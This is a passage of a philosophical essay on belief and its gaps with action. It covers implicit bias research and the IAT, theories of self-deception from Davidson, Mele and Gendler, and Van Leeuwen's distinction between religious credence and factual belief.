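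In a 2009 study on race, Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and Michael McCaslin gave students arguments for hiring more Black professors. Some students read strong arguments (for example, that the quality of teaching would improve), and others read weak ones (for example, that such hiring was becoming trendy). The strong arguments changed IAT scores more. Both sets of arguments linked Black professors with something supposedly good, so the number of pairings alone doesn't explain why the strong arguments had more effect.

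Mandelbaum's conclusion sounds like Hunter's view that Juliet really believes Black people are less intelligent, but Mandelbaum means something weaker by "belief". He holds that people automatically believe whatever they consider, before they have a chance to reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias*, this implies that someone can believe that dogs are made out of paper while also believing that they aren't. If people form beliefs this easily, almost everyone who has heard a racist claim has a racist belief, so having one doesn't distinguish Juliet from colleagues who grade fairly.

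Neil Levy agrees that associations can't explain all the data, but he thinks "belief" is also the wrong word. He calls implicit attitudes *patchy endorsements*, which have enough structure to support some inferences but not others that a belief would support. The blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* adds that beliefs, unlike implicit attitudes, make a systematic and predictable difference to what people do. On this view, we should expect Juliet's bias to change in response to some arguments but not to others that are just as good.

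*Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery* proposes that the state behind implicit bias is mental imagery, rather than an association or a belief. It uses the term broadly, for any perceptual processing not directly triggered by the senses. This would help explain why getting people to imagine things differently is one of the more effective ways to reduce bias.

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that an attitude is a trait, like courage, rather than a single mental state. Having a negative attitude toward a group means being disposed to think, feel and act negatively toward its members. Many things contribute to this disposition, including associations, beliefs, moods and self-control, and the IAT measures at most some of them. Machery makes no general prediction about what will change a bias, because some contributors might respond to argument and others to practice. He does expect indirect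 tests to agree poorly with one another, and each test alone to predict behavior only weakly.

This is close to Schwitzgebel's account, in which Juliet's quick reactions count toward what she believes no matter how her mind produces them. He could accept that they come from associations and still say that she is in between believing and not believing. The experiments on how implicit attitudes change therefore test the views of Gendler, Mandelbaum and Levy more than those of Machery or Schwitzgebel.

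### Do quick evaluations follow logic?

Many of these experiments use invented people or groups, so that participants start with no opinion. In a 2006 study, Jan De Houwer told people that certain made-up words would go with pleasant things and others with unpleasant things. Although they never saw the pairings, their IAT scores favored the words they expected to go with pleasant things, so a single statement seems to have been enough to create the preference without repeated experience.

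Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson (2015) tested whether new information could reverse an impression. They had people read many favorable things about a man called Bob, then told them one thing that seemed to reveal his real character, such as a conviction for molesting children. They measured people's implicit evaluations of Bob with the *affect misattribution procedure*, in which a face flashes up before an unfamiliar symbol and people say how pleasant the symbol is. Feelings about the face tend to influence the answer. The single fact turned people's implicit evaluations of Bob negative, despite all the favorable things they had read.

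In a related study, Thomas Mann and Ferguson told participants about a man who broke into his neighbors' houses and took precious things from the bedrooms. Participants then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children, and their implicit evaluations of him became positive. They had reinterpreted what they already knew about him, without meeting him in any new, pleasant situation.

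Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) tested inference more directly, with 3,928 participants. People read conditional statements such as "If you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere", and then saw a shape. If the blue square appeared, it followed that Ibbonif was sincere. In some of the studies, people saw a different shape, from which nothing follows about Ibbonif, though many people mistakenly conclude that he is *not* sincere. Kurdi and Dunham found that implicit evaluations followed the conclusions people drew, including the mistaken ones. This is hard to explain by co-occurrence alone, because "Ibbonif" appeared with "sincere" in both cases.

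Experiments on negation are less favorable to Mandelbaum. Paul Rozin and colleagues found that people were reluctant to drink sugar water from a bottle labeled "sodium cyanide", and even from one labeled "not sodium cyanide". In a 2013 study by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan, imaginary creatures either started or stopped pleasant and unpleasant sounds. When asked directly, people liked the creatures that stopped the unpleasant sounds. Their IAT scores depended more on whether a creature had appeared with pleasant or unpleasant sounds than on whether it had started or stopped them.

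In 2023, Kurdi, Kirsten Morehouse and Dunham combined 51 reports of experiments like these, with about 23,000 participants. They looked at cases where the relation between two things (such as "stops") suggested one evaluation and their co-occurrence suggested the opposite. On average, the relation influenced both self-reports and implicit measures more than co-occurrence did. The effect was about 0.97 standard deviations for self-reports but only 0.27 for implicit measures, and results varied widely between experiments.

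This rules out the view that implicit attitudes never respond to logic, but it also shows that they respond less reliably than self-reports do. Levy's account fits this pattern best. Some of the difference between implicit attitudes and self-reports may come from the tests, though, since a noisy measure makes any effect look smaller.

The case against associations is also weaker than it first appears. Concluding that Ibbonif is sincere involves thinking about Ibbonif and sincerity together, which could create an association. The inference would then explain how someone acquired her implicit attitude, but the attitude itself would have no logical structure. Alex Madva has argued that associations can form and change quickly, so speed doesn't settle the matter either. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, points out that if argument and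 other non-associative methods do work, the usual associative view and its main rival would both be false. The remaining options would be that associative and non-associative processes interact, or that we should say very little about the kind of process involved.

The participants had also known about Ibbonif for only a few minutes, whereas Juliet has had her bias since childhood. Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Banaji found in 2006 that people easily formed implicit preferences between two imaginary tribes, even when just asked to suppose that one was good and the other bad. But when later told that the descriptions should be switched, people changed their stated preferences far more than their implicit ones. If a preference newly formed in a laboratory can be this hard to reverse, we shouldn't expect one good argument to remove Juliet's bias.

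### What one person's score shows

All of these experiments compare group averages. To use the IAT on Juliet, we would need to know that her score reflects something lasting about her.

When the same people take an IAT twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.50 on average, according to a review of 58 studies that Greenwald and colleagues cite. Roughly half of the variation between people's scores on a given day therefore reflects stable differences between them. The rest comes and goes. Greenwald and colleagues compare the test to a blood pressure reading, which doctors repeat because one reading isn't enough. If the correlation between single tests is *r*, the average of *k* tests should have a reliability of

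*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.50 and *k* at 8, this gives 0.89, which matches what researchers found when they averaged eight tests per person over two years. This article still warns against diagnosing anyone from one score, even though 19 of the 29 people who judged its recommendations were known supporters of the IAT.

Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, calculated how uncertain a single score is. They drew 2,000 new samples from each person's reaction times and recorded how much the score varied. For the woman in the example above, with a *D* of 0.35, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.68. Project Implicit, the website where millions of people have taken the test, used to call 0.35 a "moderate" bias and 0.65 a "strong" one, so her result is consistent with almost anything from no bias to a strong bias. Someone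 who scores 0 could have a moderate bias in either direction.

The IAT was the most precise of the six measures that Cummins and Hussey compared. But their intervals come from a single session and leave out day-to-day changes, so they probably understate how imprecise a score is as a measure of someone in general. The website has since changed its feedback, which Cummins and Hussey welcome. They also point out that a perfectly precise test could still measure the wrong thing.

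Researchers who rely on the test accept much of this. In *Implicit association tests for all*, Santos, Do Bú and colleagues (2026) develop software for running IATs and call the test an important research tool, but they agree that a single IAT shouldn't be used to diagnose anyone. They note that people can fake their results when instructed to, that scores depend on whether the setting is public or private, and that people who are good at switching between tasks have an advantage.

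The test can be good at detecting group effects and still be bad at telling individuals apart. *Are we capturing individual differences?* calls this the *reliability paradox*. Psychologists tend to keep tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone, and people who differ little are hard to rank.

### Does the score predict behavior?

Juliet's students care about her reaction times only if those times are related to her grading. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues combined studies of racial and ethnic discrimination and found an average correlation of about 0.15 between IAT scores and behavior, which means the scores accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in how people behaved.

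A larger 2019 analysis by Kurdi and colleagues covered 217 reports and 36,071 participants. Implicit and explicit measures each helped to predict behavior toward other groups, with similarly small effects of 0.14 and 0.11. The results depended heavily on study design. The average correlation was 0.37 in the few studies that closely matched the test to the behavior and used the best methods, and 0.02 in a few that did neither.

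Defenders of the test can fairly say that measurement noise hides part of the connection between IAT scores and behavior. If the IAT and the measure of behavior both had a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.15. But 0.30 is still modest, and a firmly held belief would normally predict behavior better. Santos and colleagues say the IAT predicts behavior beyond what self-reports do, and they consider this a strong argument for continuing to use it, though they note that critics disagree.

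These results fit Machery's view better than the view that one hidden state explains all of Juliet's biased behavior. They also show why an IAT score couldn't replace Schwitzgebel's description of her. Being quick to pair white faces with pleasant words might count as one disposition among many, but we could observe more directly how she grades, whom she wants to hire and what surprises her.

### How long do changes last?

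If the IAT measures a state that causes behavior, changing that state should change the behavior too. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine interventions that had already looked promising, in two studies with a total of 6,321 participants. One intervention was a vivid story in which a white man attacks the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue. All nine immediately reduced pro-white scores on the IAT, but none had a lasting effect when participants were retested several hours to several days later.

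This is awkward for the view that implicit biases are ordinary beliefs, since someone who learns that a bridge is closed doesn't usually go back to believing that it's open a few days later. (Ben more or less does, which is why his case is puzzling.) It fits better with the view that they are associations, because animals often recover a conditioned response some time after extinction. But most of the nine interventions didn't offer people reasons to change their minds, so the study isn't a good test of how a convincing argument would affect implicit bias.

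Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) analyzed 492 studies with 87,418 participants. They found that implicit measures can change, but usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and that most studies looked only at the short term. The interventions changed behavior only trivially, and changes in the implicit measures didn't explain those changes in behavior. The shifts may have been too small to have a visible effect. Still, the analysis doesn't support the idea that an organization can make people treat each other more fairly by lowering their IAT scores.

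Some interventions that seemed to reduce bias may not have done so. People tend to get a more extreme score on their first IAT than on later ones, so someone who takes the test before and after a workshop will often look less biased even if the workshop did nothing. Greenwald and colleagues therefore recommend including a control group or giving everyone a practice test beforehand.

### Individuals or crowds?

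Although individual scores are unstable, the average scores of counties and states are quite stable and are often related to racial disparities there. Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed in 2017 that this is because implicit bias is mainly a feature of situations. In their "bias of crowds" model, a score reflects how easily certain ideas come to mind at the time, which depends on what people see around them. They compare implicit bias to a wave going around a stadium, which we wouldn't understand by studying one fan.

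Vuletich and Payne later reanalyzed Lai and colleagues' data by campus. Individual students' scores moved up and down, but each campus's average tended to return to its earlier level. The averages were higher on campuses that displayed Confederate monuments.

Paul Connor and Ellen Evers gave a simpler explanation in 2020. If each person has a stable bias and the test measures it badly, averaging thousands of scores will cancel out most of the errors and leave a stable result. Weighing everyone in a county on an imprecise bathroom scale would likewise give a stable average. Greenwald and colleagues accept this explanation, and they report that two scores taken far apart correlate about as well as two taken within a couple of days. If people's biases kept drifting with their circumstances, scores taken further apart should correlate less.

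I think this evidence favors Connor and Evers's view that individuals have something stable to measure. It doesn't show where the stability comes from, because most people's surroundings also stay much the same from one month to the next. To tell whether it comes from the person or the surroundings, researchers could track people who move to a place with a very different average score and see whether their own scores shift toward it. A dispositionalist can accept either result. If Juliet would stop reacting this way after a few years in another city, her bias depends on where she lives, but she still has it when she grades.

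## Does self-deception split belief and desire?

In self-deception, a hope or fear helps to produce the conflict between a person's words and actions, whereas nothing Juliet wants or hopes for explains her surprise at clever Black students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) starts from a minimal description. Because of some motive or emotion, a person seems to hold a false belief despite evidence against it, and she may also act as if she is partly aware of the truth. Philosophers disagree about almost everything else, including whether she actually holds the false belief.

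Schwitzgebel's character Nancy says that her underachieving son will soon be a top salesperson. She is a good test case if we add a few details. Suppose her son has missed his sales targets all year and his manager has warned him twice. Nancy tells her friends that he is about to turn things around, but she changes the subject when her husband mentions the warnings, and she never asks her son how his month went. She has also started putting money aside in case he needs it.

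### Two paradoxes

A man who deceives his wife about an affair knows the truth and deliberately gets her to believe something false. If Nancy deceives herself in the same way, she has to be both the deceiver and the victim.

The *static paradox* concerns her state of mind. As the deceiver, she believes her son won't succeed, and as the victim, she believes he will. It seems impossible to believe both consciously at the same time. The *dynamic paradox* concerns how she gets into this state. To carry out a plan to fool herself, she has to know the plan, but a trick doesn't usually work on someone who knows about it.

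A forgetful person can avoid both paradoxes. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) describes a prankster called Ike, who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class. Ike knows this is false, but he counts on forgetting it. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. He has deceived himself on purpose without holding contradictory beliefs at the same time. But Nancy hasn't planned anything like this, and neither have most people we call self-deceived.

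### A divided mind or a biased one?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson kept the comparison between self-deception and deceiving someone else. On his view, Nancy has both beliefs, and a boundary in her mind keeps them apart. Some other philosophers go further and treat the deceiving part of the mind almost as a second person. Davidson's view resembles fragmentation, but it adds that the unwelcome belief motivates the other one. Nancy makes herself believe that her son won't fail because she recognizes that he probably will.

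If Davidson is right, Nancy should be good at avoiding bad news, because she knows, in part of her mind, which topics would reveal it. She could happily ask her son about the office party and avoid asking about his sales figures.

Mele thinks the comparison with deceiving someone else causes the trouble. When we say "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", "deceived" just means "mistaken". Nancy can deceive herself if her wish for her son to succeed leads her to a false belief, even if she never believed the truth and never meant to fool anyone. Mele describes four ways in which a wish can do this:

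- Nancy may dismiss evidence against what she wants to believe. When the manager complains, she decides that he doesn't understand her son.
- She may count such evidence in favor of the belief. Mele's example is Sid, who decides that a classmate who won't date him is playing hard to get. Nancy might decide that companies only warn people they want to keep.
- She may dwell on the one big sale her son made in the spring and find her attention drifting away from everything else.
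- She may look for evidence where it is likely to be encouraging, for instance by asking his best friend how he is doing.

According to Mele, someone deceives herself in acquiring a belief if four conditions hold: the belief is false, her motives bias how she treats the relevant evidence, this bias causes the belief in a normal way, and the evidence she has supports the opposite claim better.

We have good evidence that motives can bias people in this way. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, the difference was much smaller and went the other way. When Kunda described the risk as modest, the women who consumed a lot were no more skeptical than the others.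 We don't need to suppose that the skeptical women first accepted the article and then talked themselves out of it.

Davidson argued that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence is against them, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it unfairly. Mele replies that evidence can threaten even someone who doesn't think it outweighs the evidence on the other side. He makes a similar point about a fictional cancer specialist, Dr. Androvna, who believes she doesn't have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters. She may just think there is a significant chance she has it. Nancy's savings may likewise show only that she has doubts.

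A harder question for Mele is why Nancy deceives herself about her son but not about everything else she would like to be true. José Luis Bermúdez thinks the best explanation is that people intend to acquire some beliefs and not others. Mele appeals instead to the consequences of being wrong. Nancy would lose little by being wrongly optimistic about her son, but she would hate to give up on him wrongly, so she demands more evidence for the bad news. If he asked her to guarantee his mortgage, false optimism could cost her a house, and we should expect her to start asking about his sales. Davidson could say that the mortgage changes what she intends, so this prediction doesn't refute him. But Mele can explain why people are selective without appealing to hidden intentions.

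Mele's critics think he has more difficulty explaining systematic avoidance. An example is a student who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, rushes off when her teacher wants to talk, and ignores an email headed "your class performance". She seems to know what she would find. Mele later added the condition that the self-deceiver consciously believes there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that suspicion could be enough to make the student afraid of the email. To decide between him and Davidson, we would need to know whether self-deceivers avoid bad news more accurately than they could if they merely suspected it.

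### Does Nancy believe it at all?

Davidson and Mele agree that Nancy believes her son will succeed. In *Self-Deception as Pretense* (2007), Tamar Gendler argues that self-deceived people typically don't believe what they tell themselves. She thinks they pretend it is true, in the sense of imagining or fantasizing it, often while believing it is false. The pretense is vivid and guides much of what they do, so it largely plays the role that belief normally plays.

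Gendler's view avoids the static paradox, because people can easily imagine something while believing the opposite. It also suggests why Nancy avoids the sales figures, since keeping up a fantasy is hard while reading a list of missed targets. We might expect the fantasy to give way when something important, such as the mortgage, depended on it.

The obvious objection is that someone who knows the truth and only pretends otherwise isn't deceived. Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, keeps part of Gendler's idea but holds that a self-deceiver ends up with a belief. If Nancy's pretense gradually turned into belief, she might have to avoid the figures at first but later be able to look at them and explain them away.

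Rowbottom and Chan apply Rowbottom's idea that confidence shifts. In their example, a husband sees evidence that his wife is having an affair, and his confidence in her drops sharply. This makes him realize how much he wants her to be faithful, so he focuses on signs of her love, and his confidence rises again. If Nancy is like him, we would expect her to look at bad news before turning away from it.

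Eric Funkhouser thinks our everyday concepts can't always settle what self-deceivers believe. When a person's words and actions conflict deeply enough, he says, it is "genuinely indeterminate what they believe". Schwitzgebel also thinks we can't accurately describe self-deceived people as believing either claim, though he notes that few philosophers agree. On his account, Nancy has some dispositions of someone who expects her son to succeed and some of someone who doesn't. Geraldine, who sometimes admits that her son smokes marijuana, is at most partially self-deceived.

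In *Self-Deception, Delusion and the Boundaries of Folk Psychology*, Bortolotti and Mameli (2012) are less pessimistic about everyday concepts. They think we can understand self-deception in ordinary terms, as belief driven by personal interests. Sophie Archer thinks we don't need to mention belief, because words like "hope", "suspicion" and "anxiety" describe these cases well enough. We can naturally say that Nancy hopes her son will succeed and suspects that he won't, but hope alone doesn't explain why she tells her friends so flatly that he will.

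Calling Nancy an in-between case doesn't explain why she avoids evidence either, because her habit of changing the subject is one of the dispositions that make her in-between. Schwitzgebel could borrow Mele's answer. Mele describes four ways of biasing evidence that lead people to deceive themselves, and these could produce a mixed set of dispositions as easily as a full belief.

### Voices and cold water

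Some psychologists have tried to show that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) set out to find people who held two contradictory beliefs, were unaware of one of them, and had a motive for being unaware of it. They had 60 undergraduates identify recorded voices, including their own. When students failed to recognize their own voice, changes in their skin conductance still suggested recognition. In a second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, they first arranged for students to succeed or fail at a task. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voice, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's.

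A skin response is weak evidence of a belief. Mele suggests that people's bodies may react to their own voice before they form even an unconscious belief about whose voice it is. He also cites Douglas and Gibbins, who found in 1983 that people had similar skin responses to the voices of acquaintances. In *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), Gibbins and Douglas maintained that the original results can be explained without self-deception. The second experiment suggests that students' feelings about themselves affected their mistakes, but Mele can accept this because a motive can bias someone's answer even if she has no hidden true belief.

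Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercising. Some students heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerated the cold better after exercise, and others heard that such people tolerated it less well. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance changed in whichever direction supposedly went with a long life.

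Most of the students denied having tried to change their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they hadn't tried while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele thinks the second belief is unnecessary, because the students only had to want good news about their health and believe that a change in tolerance would be good news. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but believes that she just wants to be a lawyer. Her desire for their love can motivate her even if she doesn't know, consciously or unconsciously, that it's her reason for going.

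A more recent study found signs of a middle ground between honesty and lying. Dolan (2026) reports in *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* that researchers at the University of Turin gave 32 volunteers logic puzzles. A computer then told each volunteer, at random, that they were definitely among the best, definitely among the worst, or only probably one or the other. Whatever they heard, they had to persuade a supposed expert in lie detection that they were among the best. They sweated least when told they were definitely among the best, most when told they were definitely among the worst, and somewhere in between when the result was uncertain.

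The researchers interpret the uncertain condition as a form of self-deception. But they had told everyone to claim a top score, and a person who doesn't know whether her claim is true may be a little nervous without deceiving herself. The volunteers also rated how persuasive they had been, and we can't infer from those ratings how well they believed they had done.

### Does it help to fool others?

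The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. Liars may sweat or look shifty, but someone who believes what she is saying has nothing to hide. Mele points out that this works best if self-deceivers don't keep the true belief, because even an unconscious one might give them away, as the students' skin responses supposedly did in Gur and Sackeim's experiment.

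In 2011, Trivers and William von Hippel applied the idea to overconfidence. They argued that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they would otherwise feel, which helps them get ahead socially. But some critics complain that little data supports the proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*.

Critics have raised other doubts about Trivers's proposal. Some data suggest that people find high self-deceivers less trustworthy. People are also bad at detecting lies. If Nancy's friends would believe her whether or not she believed herself, deceiving herself does little to help her persuade them. Self-deceivers also sometimes fool only themselves.

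### What does Nancy want?

In Mele's main examples, people want a claim to be true. Dana Nelkin thinks self-deception is driven by a desire to *believe* the claim. Her view can explain why people sometimes deceive themselves into believing something unpleasant. Someone afraid of a fire may convince herself that she left the stove on. She doesn't want it to be on, but she may want to believe it is, because then she will go back and check. Mele thinks other motives can explain such cases, including concern about how bad it would be to be wrong about the stove.

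The students in the cold water experiment could produce a sign that they would live long by keeping an arm in the water, but they could not lengthen their lives that way. Their behavior therefore makes more sense if they wanted to believe that they were healthy, though they may also have confused producing the sign with improving their health.

Nancy may have to choose between the two desires. Suppose a sales coach could probably improve her son's results, but wants to go through his figures with Nancy first. She should agree if she mainly wants him to succeed, but she may find a reason not to meet if she mainly wants to believe that he will. She might also compromise by paying for the coach and skipping the meeting. Schwitzgebel treats wanting as a pattern of dispositions too, so there may be no clear answer as to which she wants more.

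A friend who hopes to help Nancy has to judge what Nancy wants. If she wants her son to succeed, the friend should tell her about the coach. If she wants to believe in her son, the friend could satisfy her by praising him, but this would be poor help if he lost his job as a result.

The friend also has to consider what Nancy believes. If Davidson or Gendler is right, she already knows how her son is doing and would learn nothing new from the figures. It might help more to make the truth easier to face, perhaps by discussing what other work he could do. If Mele is right, she may need someone she trusts to go through the evidence with her. Some philosophers recommend this as a general protection against self-deception, because other people can notice biases we miss in ourselves.

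It might even be best to leave Nancy alone. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett have suggested that parents' inflated opinions of their children may help the children thrive. But Nancy's optimism could harm her son if it kept him in the wrong career. Linehan has argued that the more harm we could do to others by acting on a belief, the more carefully we ought to check it. By that standard, Nancy can keep boasting to her friends, but she should look at the sales figures before she advises her son to turn down another job.

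## Is religious belief a different attitude from factual belief?

Nancy has to work to stay optimistic about her son, but many religious people seem to live with a gap between their words and actions without such effort. A Christian may say on Sunday that God sees everything, then on Tuesday do things he would never do if his mother were watching. Preachers have long complained about "once-a-week Christians" like him.

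In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes, just as "jade" covers two minerals. *Factual belief* is our matter-of-fact attitude to claims such as "dogs have noses". *Religious credence* is a reverential attitude that forms part of a person's identity. He uses this distinction to explain conflicts between people's religious words and their actions without assuming that they are lying or deceiving themselves. He developed the theory in a book, *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023).

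Religious and factual belief differ in attitude rather than content. Jennifer missed the news of Margaret Thatcher's death in April 2013 and still believes that Thatcher is alive. Sam, a devout Christian, believes that Jesus Christ is alive. An obituary would change Jennifer's mind at once, but it is hard to say what would change Sam's.

### Two maps

Schwitzgebel, who reviewed *Religion as Make-Believe* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists four marks of factual belief in Van Leeuwen's theory:

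- It is *involuntary*. Someone who looks in the fridge and sees beer can't help believing that it is there.
- It is *vulnerable to evidence*. If she looks again and the beer is gone, so is her belief.
- It is *active in every setting*. Van Leeuwen's beliefs about Napoleon don't usually affect how he orders pizza, but they would if the shop gave a discount for Napoleon trivia.
- It *governs other attitudes*. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that marble sinks. Imagining this doesn't make them believe that the real statue is under water.

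Imagining has none of these marks. In a 1996 experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, an adult and a child pretended that a piece of Playdough was a cookie, and then the adult took a real bite. The children were surprised, so they must have kept track of what it was while treating it as a cookie. Van Leeuwen thinks many religious people also use two "maps" at once, with the religious one lying over the factual one like a colored transparency. (Some philosophers explain delusions in a similar way, as a kind of imagining.)

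He thinks religious credence differs from mere imagining in three ways. People who act on it feel they are doing right. They also elaborate on it freely. In 1741, for example, the preacher Jonathan Edwards told his congregation that God was angrier with many living people than with many of those already in hell, which nothing in the Bible implies. Finally, credence depends on a special kind of authority. A church may fire its pastor for having an affair, but a company is unlikely to fire a computer consultant for having one.

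Credence also marks who belongs to a group. A Catholic shows that she is a Catholic by professing that bread becomes the body of Christ. The strangeness of the doctrine helps, because a claim that everyone had to accept on the evidence couldn't distinguish members from outsiders.

### The ancestor and the corpse

Van Leeuwen's best case comes from the Vezo of Madagascar. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris told some of them a story about religious ritual and gave others a plain description of a corpse, then asked whether the dead man could still see or think. People who had heard the ritual story were more likely to say yes.

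According to Van Leeuwen, a Vezo man can have a religious credence that a dead ancestor sees and a factual belief that the ancestor is a lifeless corpse. The ritual activates the credence. Someone who thinks there is only one kind of belief might say instead that the man believes the ancestor can see during a ritual but not at other times. But then the man would have to believe that the ancestor comes to life and dies again as he walks in and out of the ritual, and nothing suggests that the Vezo think this.

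Van Leeuwen argues that the mourners' factual belief guides their behavior even during the ritual, since they still carry the body and don't expect it to move by itself. He is replying to the objection that the factual belief stops guiding behavior during the ritual, just as the credence does outside it. If he is right, only the credence stops guiding behavior, and two ordinary beliefs that alternated wouldn't produce this asymmetry.

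The experiment shows less than this, because people were only *more likely* to attribute thoughts to the dead after the ritual story. We would expect the same result if they were unsure and the story made one answer seem more plausible.

Van Leeuwen relies on other groups for the other marks. The Maya-speaking Itza' profess that some people turn into animals, but they don't worry that their pork chop used to be a person. That is good evidence that the doctrine doesn't govern their beliefs about food. His evidence about cults is weaker. In a study by Sauvayre, a conflict of values, such as learning that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of leaving in 71 percent of cases. Van Leeuwen concludes that the members hadn't held their doctrines because of evidence. But they had learned those doctrines from the guru, and Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, points out that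 trusted testimony can justify beliefs that look bizarre to outsiders. Finding out that the guru couldn't be trusted was therefore a reason to doubt what he had taught them.

### Levy's physicist

Levy had already rejected the distinction in 2017 in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, which surveys evidence that beliefs about ordinary matters also depend on context, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behavior in many settings. His explanation is *fluency*, or how easily someone can retrieve an idea and think with it. A physicist knows that an object dropped from rest falls a distance of ½*gt*² in *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. She doesn't use the formula to judge when a falling ball will land, because it is too slow to think with. We don't conclude that she only half believes the formula or has a special attitude to it.

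Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, replies that "God is watching" isn't like a formula. Popular religious ideas spread partly because they are easy to think with, though difficult theology may not be. He cites Duhaime's study of Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, who chose how much to give to charity. Everyone who chose while the call to prayer was audible picked the most generous option, compared with fewer than half of those who chose in the next twenty minutes. The idea of a watchful God is unlikely to have become harder to understand in that time, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference.

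Van Leeuwen is right about this, but people can still forget an easy idea. Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, though they knew all along that speeding could cost them money. The call to prayer may remind the shopkeepers of God in the same way. Ben also needs a reminder that the bridge is closed, and nobody would call his attitude to the bridge reverential. Van Leeuwen allows that people sometimes forget their factual beliefs, so he would need to show that the shopkeepers hadn't simply stopped thinking about God.

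He also complains that Levy's examples aren't factual beliefs in his sense. One of them is the belief that a task was dull, which is partly an evaluation. Better examples would be that a die has six sides, or that the vet charges money. This saves the definition, but if factual beliefs are mostly as mundane as these, many secular beliefs will lack some of their marks too. Schwitzgebel's examples include a parent's belief that his teenage daughter has a great eye for fashion, and the belief that the races are intellectually equal. We ignore some of the evidence against such beliefs, and we partly choose to hold them. Religious belief could therefore differ from the belief that dogs have teeth without differing from these.

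### Dying and killing for a doctrine

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne object that people make great sacrifices for their doctrines and sometimes kill for them. They think the simplest explanation is that these people take the doctrines to be true.

Van Leeuwen answers that willingness to die is a sign of something other than factual belief. If someone threatened to kill him unless he denied that leaves grow on plants, he would deny it. A martyr who won't deny a doctrine must have some further attachment to it.

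This answer works well for people who die rather than *say* something, but less well for people whose actions make sense only if the doctrine is true. For example, a father might refuse medicine for his sick daughter because he expects prayer to cure her. He wants her to live, and he would be risking her life for nothing if he didn't expect the prayer to work. If he were refusing out of loyalty to his church instead, we would expect him to look for a way to get the medicine secretly.

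Van Leeuwen would say such people have an *extremist credence*, which guides action in every setting and governs many other attitudes but still doesn't respond to evidence. He thinks this is a vice, and proposes that the more widely an attitude guides someone, the more it should respond to evidence. By the same reasoning, a credence that guides action only in its proper setting is immune to criticism for lacking evidence. In *Tonia Lombrozo at NPR* (2014), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Coyne accuses the paper of trying to "buttress" religion. But Van Leeuwen nowhere claims that religious doctrines are true, and the immunity he describes doesn't cover the father.

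The extra category makes the theory harder to test. If a believer acts on a doctrine only in church, he has a religious credence. If he acts on it everywhere, he has either a factual belief or an extremist credence, depending on how he responds to evidence. The theory has a label for each result, so Van Leeuwen can be wrong only about how common each kind of believer is.

### How common is make-believe?

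In his review, Schwitzgebel objects that Van Leeuwen's book has no systematic evidence on how many people fit its theory and how many are "true believers", though its title suggests that make-believe is the normal case. True believers have a single map of the world with God on it and reject whatever conflicts with it. Van Leeuwen agrees that they exist, and Schwitzgebel accepts that some other people fit the theory. For example, a man at a Passover Seder might say that God spared the firstborn sons of Israel, and later insist that nothing of the kind ever happened.

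Whole practices may fit badly too. Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in a commentary on *Religious credence is not factual belief*, gives the example of rain dances. People perform them to get rain, and anyone can see whether it rains. Van Leeuwen had discussed a similar case, a splinter group in Papua New Guinea that held elaborate rituals to bring back its ancestors. When the ancestors didn't come, the group broke up. He suggests that surviving religions are mostly immune to evidence because the doctrines that evidence could refute have died out. That may explain which doctrines survive, but people could still have an ordinary factual belief in a doctrine that evidence can't refute.

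Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, similarly attributes the difference to the content of religious claims rather than to a special attitude. Van Leeuwen's best reply is that people can have the same attitude to claims that aren't religious. A student who misread his history book may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist has something closer to a religious credence in the same claim. Van Leeuwen (2026), discussing *Religion as Make-Believe*, writes that "anything can be sacralized" and sees a similar attitude in people for whom denying climate change has become part of their identity.

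### "Thinks" and "believes"

If religious and factual belief are different attitudes, ordinary speakers may have noticed the difference. Larisa Heiphetz, Casey Landers and Van Leeuwen found that Americans tend to say that Zane *believes* that Jesus turned water into wine, but that Nick *thinks* that George Washington was the first U.S. president.

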